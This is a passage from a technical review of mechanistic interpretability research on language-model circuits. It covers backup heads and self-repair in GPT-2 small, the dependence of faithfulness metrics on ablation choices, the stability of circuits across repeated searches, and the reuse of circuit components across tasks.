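The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight heads by removing the name movers and seeing which heads took over. Gong and colleagues addressed this by using only measurements from the intact model to pick five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation recovered these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

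Removing just any three heads doesn't expose the backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 other sets of three heads for ones whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth, and across the 16 closest matches the average AUC was only 0.40. They also checked that the backups' reaction affects the output. After removing the name movers, they fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

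Measuring twice has so far shown a clear advantage only in GPT-2 small, and the evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across 12 tests involving four types of head, the rank correlation between a head's score and its contribution to the repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads. Choosing the ten by conditional co-ablation did more damage than choosing them at random in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. But the attribution method that uses only the intact model averaged 6.9 times as much damage as random choice.

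### Compensation as a constant opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components behind self-repair already oppose the removed component at a fixed strength before ablation, rather than switching on when it fails. Ablation, in their account, merely releases this opposition. Copy suppression works this way, and they think the same principle explains self-repair in general.

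Comparing a model with and without a component gives only two data points, which is too few to show how other components compensate, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the removed signal. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true, using pairs of one true and one false statement that differ in a single fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carry more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

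Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. With midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0, its value is the same for both statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict.

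Ablating the neuron by fixing it at a value $v$ gives a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which moves the activation well past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which strengthens the signal that the experimenter meant to remove. Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of 0 on average, but not for every pair. For name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small, mean ablation gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

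At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of later units. They gave the unit the activation it has on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution $E_r$ means that unit $r$ supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they propose the law

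$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is called a *counterweight*, because it supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is called a *relay*, because it passes the core's signal on.

Their units are mostly single MLP neurons, along with some directions in the outputs of heads and MLP blocks. They tested 81 units that come after the core, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The claim that 68 of 81 follow the law is based on this test, which checks only the slope and not how close the response is to a straight line.

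The lines fit fairly well. When fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1, they explained 65% to 91% of the variance at ±0.5, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the response at ±0.5 better, so the true response curves slightly. It flattens outside the range from −1 to 1, where the law no longer holds.

The values below illustrate the account with one counterweight from each model. They are contributions on true statements, calculated from the fitted lines.

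| Model | Normal core (dose 1) | No signal (dose 0) | Opposite signal (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.06 | −0.33 | +0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.94 | −1.78 | −0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.01 |

All four neurons push the model away from the right verdict, both in the normal model and when the core's signal is gone. They compensate only by pushing less strongly once the signal is gone. This is good evidence that they are not dormant backups, although Ahmad and colleagues picked these examples from among the best fits.

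The slopes probably reflect connections the model learned in training, because their size can be partly predicted from the weights. Units whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The same alignment predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so this relationship isn't specific to compensation.

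The main results come from one task, with a verdict at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to those units.

They tested the law on the Mary and John task, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven passed, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for head 10.7, and the next was −0.13. Only six of Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads are in layers after the core, and four of those passed. The other two, heads 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. When the normal run was defined another way, all ten heads passed.

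Head 10.6 is also Gong and colleagues' example of a typical dormant backup, because its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. They also removed 10.0, but that head is in the same layer as 10.6 and can't affect its output, so the disagreement must come from the kind of intervention or the measure. For example, the total effect that Ahmad and colleagues measured includes the response of heads in layer 11, which may cancel some of what 10.6 adds.

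### Backup or counterweight?

The backup and counterweight accounts can predict the same amount of compensation. Suppose a name mover head writes $A$ towards the right answer, with $A = 1$ normally and $A = 0$ after removal. A backup head would write $0.7(1-A)$, and a counterweight head would write $-0.7A$. The output is the sum of what the name mover and the other head write, so removing the name mover lowers it by $0.3$ in both cases.

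| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Head's contribution when $A = 1$ | 0 | −0.7 |
| Head's contribution when $A = 0$ | 0.7 | 0 |
| Output of the intact model | 1 | 0.3 |
| Output with only the name mover removed | 0.7 | 0 |
| Output with only the other head zeroed | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing the name mover raises both contributions by 0.7, so the output falls by 0.3 instead of 1 in both models. Measuring only this rise therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Gong and colleagues found an example of this problem when they ranked heads by the change in direct effect. The top heads repeatedly included head 10.7, which normally works against the right answer.

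Zeroing the other head in the intact model separates the two cases. Zeroing the backup leaves the output at 1, while zeroing the counterweight raises it from 0.3 to 1. Conditional co-ablation also separates them. When the first head is removed, the size of the backup's effect grows from 0 to 0.7, which gives a positive score, and the size of the counterweight's effect shrinks from 0.7 to 0, which gives a negative score.

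The slope in the dose law doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. With $A$ as the dose, the backup writes $0.7 - 0.7\lambda$ and the counterweight writes $-0.7\lambda$. Both responses are linear with a slope of −0.7, so Ahmad and colleagues would call both heads counterweights. The two heads differ only in $\text{own}_r$. Negative slopes for the backup heads of GPT-2 small therefore don't show that those heads oppose the right answer in the intact model.

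The two cases also differ in how much of the output remains after the name mover is removed. The backup preserves 70% of it, while the counterweight preserves none because a head that only stops opposing an answer can't produce one. In the Mary and John task, about 90% of the logit difference remains, so something must still be writing "Mary". The backup heads' direct effect of 1.68 is consistent with them doing this.

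Gong and colleagues' own data suggest that each account is partly right about these heads. They scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps and, at each step, measured the average loss from also ablating one backup head:

| Name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating one backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The loss rises in almost equal steps, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, with no sign of a threshold at which the heads switch on. But it is positive from the start. On average, the backup heads already help a little in the intact model and about twice as much once the name movers are gone, so they are neither fully dormant nor reducing support for the answer.

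An average over eight such different heads can hide opposite behaviours, and it leaves out the other heads that supply half of the compensation. To decide between the accounts, someone would need to measure each head separately:

1. Take GPT-2 small and several Mary and John templates, with the right name first in half of the sentences.
2. Set the name movers to doses of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, using pairs of prompts in which the two names trade roles.
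3. At each dose, ablate one other head and record the signed change in the logit difference. Replace the head's output with its mean over sentences about unrelated people, then repeat with zero to check that the result doesn't depend on this choice.
4. Repeat the measurements with the normalisation scale fixed, and with the later heads held at their outputs from before step 3, to separate the head's own contribution from the reactions of others.

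Heads 9.0 and 9.7 would make useful controls, because their outputs can't respond to 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0. The loss at the two ends of the range would classify each of the other heads:

| Loss at dose 1 | Loss at dose 0 | Type of head |
|---|---|---|
| About zero | Positive | Dormant backup |
| Positive | More positive | Active head that takes on more of the work |
| Negative | Zero or less negative | Counterweight |
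| Negative | Positive | Counterweight that becomes a backup |

Intermediate doses would show whether the head switches on at some point or responds in proportion to the dose. Most of the backup heads are probably already active and simply contribute more. Head 10.7 should start as a counterweight, but it may well belong in the last row, because Wang and colleagues found that it supports the right answer after the name movers are removed.

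## Checking that a circuit is stable and not one of many

Backup heads give a model more than one way to produce the same answer. A search for a small faithful circuit has to leave some of these out, and a second search may leave out different ones. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule this out, nor does it rule out a circuit that combines two mechanisms, each used on half of the prompts. The score might also have been much lower with a different kind of ablation.

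### Faithfulness depends on the test

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the Mary and John circuit from one test, a mean ablation that left each circuit head intact only at the token positions where it has a role. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
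|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of means | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences with the right name second instead of first | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt | Much higher |

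The difference in the last row comes from whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 538%.

Scores also varied widely between individual prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average while being far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others.

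Miller and colleagues tested whether the type of ablation changes which circuit is correct, using tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in this model gets only the token positions through its edge from the input. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt (patching) changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the position information. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching.

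An earlier comparison tested three search methods on this model. The methods were based on patching, but the comparison graded them against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues graded edge-based versions of the methods against the patching circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

They recommend ablating edges if the circuit is made of edges, and distinguishing between token positions if the circuit specifies them. Beyond that, they think there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to do.

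### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
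- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the experimenters added at random.

The tests were applied to six circuits. Two were in compiled models, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from earlier research on trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
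| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a Python function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date range | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues describe the circuits that failed as far from random subgraphs, and the tests are deliberately strict. The equivalence test depends only on which score is higher, so a circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails. For the same reason, a circuit that scores far above the model on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass. The independence test can also be too lenient. A model that kept a constant logit difference of 2 after its circuit was removed would pass, even though much of the behaviour had survived.

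The minimality failures are easier to act on. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from two of the published circuits with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

### Scoring search methods at many sizes

Comparing two search methods at a single circuit size can favour whichever happens to do well at that size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), instead ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

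$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so zero is best. A faithfulness of 108% therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD.

The benchmark fixes the corrupted prompts for every task and keeps a private test set. For the Mary and John task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, attribution methods and learned masks found the best circuits.

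These scores depend little on very small circuits, because sizes below 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the range. Suppose one method's circuits are perfectly faithful from 0.1% of the edges upwards, while another's score zero until they reach 10%. With the benchmark's ten sizes, the two methods' CPRs are 0.999 and 0.925, although the second needs a hundred times as many edges to be faithful.

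*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, the entries that found circuits most effectively combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Different circuits for the same copying task

If two searches return different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tries to distinguish these possibilities by changing the words in a prompt while keeping the task the same. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should copy the target.

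Each prompt contains 16 distinct words, all from one of four bands. The bands group words by how often they occur in the model's training data and are matched for word length. A fifth condition, the control, draws words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own condition. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

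The table compares how similar the circuits look with how well they transfer. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
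| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and statistical tests ruled out chance as the explanation. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. But a circuit found on one condition worked nearly as well on the others, so differences in edges alone don't show that these models process rare words separately.

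Most of the structural variation came from the search itself. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of the edges for a given band appeared in all three runs. The circuits from those runs still performed about equally well on one another's prompts.

In the same model, the averages combine very different scores. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The paper attributes this to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That is plausible, but it also means the circuits for common words leave out edges that matter for rare ones. The bands may all share one mechanism but depend on different amounts of it.

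### The shared core

The edges that appeared in all five conditions alone kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

A small example shows how a strict core can fail when a majority core works. Suppose a model needs any three of four interchangeable edges, and five searches return these circuits:

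| Search | Edges kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, d |
| 3 | a, c, d |
| 4 | b, c, d |
| 5 | a, b, c |

No edge appears in all five circuits, so the strict core is empty. Each of the four edges appears in at least three circuits, so the majority core contains all four and works. Because the majority core is also larger than any single circuit, its size should always be reported.

The paper also measures how much accuracy improves when each condition's own edges are added to the strict core. In the largest model, these edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and 73 on the others, compared with 1 point for the same number of random edges. The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition. That description is hard to reconcile with its other findings that such edges contribute almost nothing and that the entire gap between the strict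 core and the full circuit is 76 points. The added edges probably included every circuit edge outside the strict core. If so, the experiment largely repeats the transfer test.

Another experiment swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, swapping at the best layer made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. In most of these models the best layer was near the last, where the stream at that position has to contain the answer anyway, so this experiment adds little to the transfer results.

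### Could the method have found a real difference?

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the same procedure can detect a difference when there is one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query word. Under the other, it ignores the prompt and answers from a table memorised in training.

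Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks there did the reverse. This check involved no circuit search, so it established independently that the rules used different components.

The researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests on these six models:

| Comparison | Edge overlap | Transfer |
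|---|---|---|
| Same rule, repeated runs | 0.789 | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| Different rules | 0.211 | Accuracy of 58% |

Each prompt's answer was scored against the answer under the other rule, so 58% is close to guessing between the two. Random circuits of the same size would have an overlap of 0.141, so the two circuits shared little. The procedure can clearly detect two mechanisms that use separate components, but it is less certain that it would detect a subtler difference in a large pretrained model.

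The main pattern also held in a second task, subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Depending on the model, the majority core recovered an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy. The circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger this time, and the difference in transfer between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models. This supports the paper's view that the earlier difference came from circuit size.

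The study tested both tasks on one family of models. Because an ACDC edge covers all token positions, the study also couldn't show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions.

### Testing edges or whole components

A head can be in a circuit because of only one of its edges. Suppose a search keeps the edge from head A to head B, and A also sends its output to head C and to the logits. An edge-level test keeps only the edge from A to B and corrupts the other two. A source-level test keeps all three, because A is the source of at least one selected edge.

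In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the strict core of the largest model was about 12% accurate at the edge level and about 97% accurate at the source level, an 85-point gap that the paper highlights. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A reader who saw only the source-level test would think the strict core was nearly sufficient.

The average gap must be smaller for ordinary circuits from the same model. They already averaged 88% at the edge level, so a source-level test could add at most 12 points. The problem is worst for circuits that leave out many necessary edges.

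Miller and colleagues found the opposite on the Mary and John circuit, where testing edges gave higher scores than testing heads. This may be because they measured the logit difference, which rises when the test removes connections that favour the wrong name, whereas the copying study measured accuracy. So an edge-level test won't always give the lower score. The better reason to use it is that it tests the circuit the search returned.

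### Several explanations for one small network

The most thorough evidence that circuits aren't unique comes from networks small enough to check completely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, and then tested every possible explanation against the usual criteria.

A single network could contain several circuits that made no errors, and a circuit could have several valid interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique explanation either, because several algorithms matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

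For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" has at least two natural algorithms:

- Check that A or B is true, and that they aren't both true.
- Check for A without B, then for B without A, and accept either.

The two algorithms agree on all four possible inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs alone which one a network uses. Intervening on the network's internal states rules out some candidates, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one often remains.

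### When one circuit combines several mechanisms

Finding a single circuit doesn't show that the model has a single mechanism. Most search methods average each edge's score over all the prompts, so they still produce one circuit when different prompts trigger two different mechanisms.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. They kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured faithfulness on each task.

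| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both because the search combined two circuits. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both, and 2% in neither. Measuring faithfulness did not reveal this. A limit of 5% of the model's edges is easily large enough to include two circuits. In GPT-2 small, it would allow about 1,600 edges.

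Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary and John sentence or asking about a different box. They compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of the two works on the other variant | 86 |
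| Neither works on the other variant | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 in the middle row are harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Unlike in the copying study, differences in circuit size can't explain these results, because all the circuits contain the same share of edges.

Rai and colleagues used questions about the first object listed to find one circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on questions of this kind but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

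Some of these failures may come from the search. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the loss exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts, but this doesn't account for how much a circuit changes when the search is repeated. Edge overlap didn't distinguish the outcomes well. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

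As a remedy, they propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and search for a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, and test them by measuring each circuit's faithfulness on the other clusters.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also describes work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found such groups in the Mary and John task itself. They traced a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and the circuits fell into "prompt families" that followed the sentence template. A name mover could keep its role across families while carrying different internal signals. They didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on another, so the families could still be different versions of one mechanism.

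Grouping also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. It scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on each subtask and linked subtasks whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This gave about five groups, including one for sums with a longer first number and one for sums with a longer second number. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 gave only one group.

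The groups corresponded to differences in performance. Reversing the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the order doesn't affect the sum. This suggests that the model handles the two orders differently, but the comparison used only edge rankings and accuracy and did not test transfer between circuits.

### Circuits after further training

A circuit describes one set of weights, but developers often keep training a model after someone has studied it. Some methods update only the components in the circuit and freeze the rest, which makes sense only if the circuit stays in roughly the same components as the weights change.

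Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits while they trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on specific tasks. Their units are individual weight matrices. If $I(e)$ is the size of edge $e$'s effect on the output, the distance between the circuits before and after training is

$$\text{distance} = \sum_e |\,I_{\text{after}}(e) - I_{\text{before}}(e)\,|$$

The measure is then rescaled to make tasks comparable. The circuits changed substantially, even for tasks that the models already did well. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. Freezing everything outside the original circuit could therefore freeze components that the model would otherwise have come to use.

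The same study measured how closely edge rankings agree between two random samples of a task's data, and found lower agreement for attention than for MLP blocks. Part of the larger movement in attention may therefore be noise. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would give a baseline for that noise. The distance also shows only that the edges' effects have changed. Running the old circuit with the new weights and measuring its faithfulness would show whether it still works.

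A circuit's individual components can change during pretraining while its algorithm stays the same. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found this when they followed the Mary and John circuit and one other through the pretraining of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### A procedure for checking a circuit

These checks need more than one search, but they use the same tools as the original experiment:

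1. **Fix the test in advance.** State the units, the replacement values, the measure and how the circuit's size will be chosen. Changing these between circuits would make their scores impossible to compare.
2. **Divide the prompts into conditions.** Use differences that might matter, such as template, word frequency or length. Clustering prompts by their edge scores can suggest others.
3. **Repeat the search.** Run it at least three times per condition, with new prompts each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least five for models with a billion or more parameters.
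4. **Test the edges.** On prompts not used in the search, ablate every edge outside the circuit, including the unselected outputs of the circuit's own components. Report the spread over prompts as well as the average, and repeat the test with a second kind of ablation.
5. **Test every circuit on every condition.** Compare the loss between conditions with the loss between repeated runs of the same condition. Use circuits of equal size if possible.
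6. **Report the shared core.** Keep the edges found in most runs and test them as a circuit of their own. Give the core's size and accuracy, along with the share of edges that appeared in every run.
7. **Include a positive control.** Apply the same steps to two behaviours already known to use different components, to check that the procedure can tell them apart.

The search takes the most compute. Finding the 75 circuits in the copying study took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 per circuit, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. A larger model may require a faster search method, with direct patching to check the edges it selects.

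For two conditions whose circuits look different, the transfer results suggest how to interpret the difference:

| Transfer between conditions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Works both ways | Interchangeable versions of one mechanism |
| Works one way | One circuit includes more of a shared mechanism, or the mechanisms partly overlap |
| Fails both ways, but works between repeated runs | Different mechanisms |
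| Fails even between repeated runs | An unreliable search |

Transfer in both directions can still be misleading if each condition contains the same mixture of mechanisms. Both circuits would then include all of those mechanisms and pass every test in the table, so it is worth clustering the prompts within each condition before accepting the first explanation.

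## Testing whether different tasks use separate circuits

A circuit can be faithful, necessary and stable across searches even if the model uses it for every task. To test whether circuits are modular, researchers have to ablate one task's circuit and measure how performance on other tasks changes.

### Building a table of damage

The tasks should include some with nothing obvious in common. The test has four steps:

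1. Find a circuit for each task, using the same method, units and rule for circuit size.
2. Measure how many units each pair of circuits has in common.
3. Ablate each circuit in turn and record the model's accuracy on every task, with prompts that the search didn't use.
4. Repeat step 3 with random sets of units from outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type.

The usual measure for step 2 is the overlap score from the copying study, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 heads that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If each circuit is a random share $s$ of the units, the expected index is about $s/(2-s)$, which is 0.05 for circuits of 10% and 0.18 for circuits of 30%.

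Two circuits may share units that hardly matter, so overlap alone can't show whether the tasks use separate circuits. Step 3 measures what the shared units do. The table shows invented results, in percentage points of accuracy lost, for two models that both score 95% on each task when intact.

| What the experimenter ablates | Modular model: names | Modular model: addition | Shared model: names | Shared model: addition |
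|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names circuit | 80 | 6 | 80 | 77 |
| Addition circuit | 5 | 82 | 78 | 82 |
| Matched random set | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

It is safest to compare numbers within a column. Some tasks are more fragile than others, so a comparison along a row could reflect the tasks instead of the circuit. Li and Subramani summarise each column with a *specificity gap*. If $d_A(B)$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, then

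$$\text{gap}(A) = d_A(A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} d_A(B)$$

For names, the gap is 80 − 5 = 75 points in the modular model and 80 − 78 = 2 points in the shared model.

A gap near zero can also mean that the ablation was too destructive. If removing either circuit leaves the model unable to produce sensible text, both drops equal the model's full accuracy, so the gap is zero even if each task also uses some mechanisms the other doesn't. Ablating smaller parts of each circuit can reveal a difference that the full ablation hides.

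### Earlier findings of reuse

The best-known example of two tasks sharing a circuit comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). The paper compares the Mary and John task with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and then copy one of several candidates from earlier in the prompt.

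Merullo and colleagues used path patching and found that the two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads found in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about two heads. The names circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover head. In their place, the colours circuit had three "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the question to the last position. Blocking these heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the accuracy expected from guessing among three colours.

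The inhibition heads were active on the colours task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. They had to know the wrong answers to do this, so the rise doesn't show that the model could do the task by itself. But after the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The inhibition heads therefore influence the mover heads in both tasks, which counting shared heads could not have shown.

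Merullo and colleagues also point out that circuits for different tasks don't always overlap like this. The circuit other researchers found in GPT-2 small for completing a date range shares essentially no heads or roles with the Mary and John circuit.

More closely related tasks also share components. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 were important for all three. Removing 9.1 from the circuit reduced the logit difference by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. The MLP block in layer 9 was even more important, and on most prompts the right answer emerged only after that block.

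Lan and colleagues then ablated the heads from each sequence circuit in Llama-2-7B and gave the model two-digit addition and subtraction problems. The model got between 92% and 100% of them wrong, compared with 33% for addition and 20% for subtraction when they ablated random components. This is good evidence that the heads matter for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that they matter only for numbers and sequences, because every prompt in the main comparison involved one or the other. An unrelated question, such as one about a capital city, would have helped test this.

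Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, included such a control. They patched Pythia and Gemma 3 models on two kinds of grammatical construction. The first involves a word such as "who" that fills a gap later in the sentence, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". The second involves words such as "any", which need a negation, a question or something similar before them.

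In Pythia-1B, the seven constructions with gaps depended on the same few heads, particularly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. The control task, matching capitals to countries, showed a different pattern. The eight constructions with "any" or "ever" had no common pattern, although linguists have often tried to explain them with a single rule. Tasks that textbooks group together may or may not share heads in a model, so this has to be tested.

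### Reusing and combining circuits for string edits

Instead of removing a circuit, a researcher can keep only the circuit and see which other tasks it can do. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, did this with a model of 58 million parameters that they had trained to edit strings. It is an encoder-decoder, which reads the whole input before it starts writing, and it isn't a general language model. They learned a mask over the coordinates of attention and MLP outputs for each of ten operations, including these:

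| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The largest circuit kept 39% of the coordinates, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of 0.24, so some of these values may be no higher than chance. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they did worse on one another's tasks than many pairs that overlapped less.

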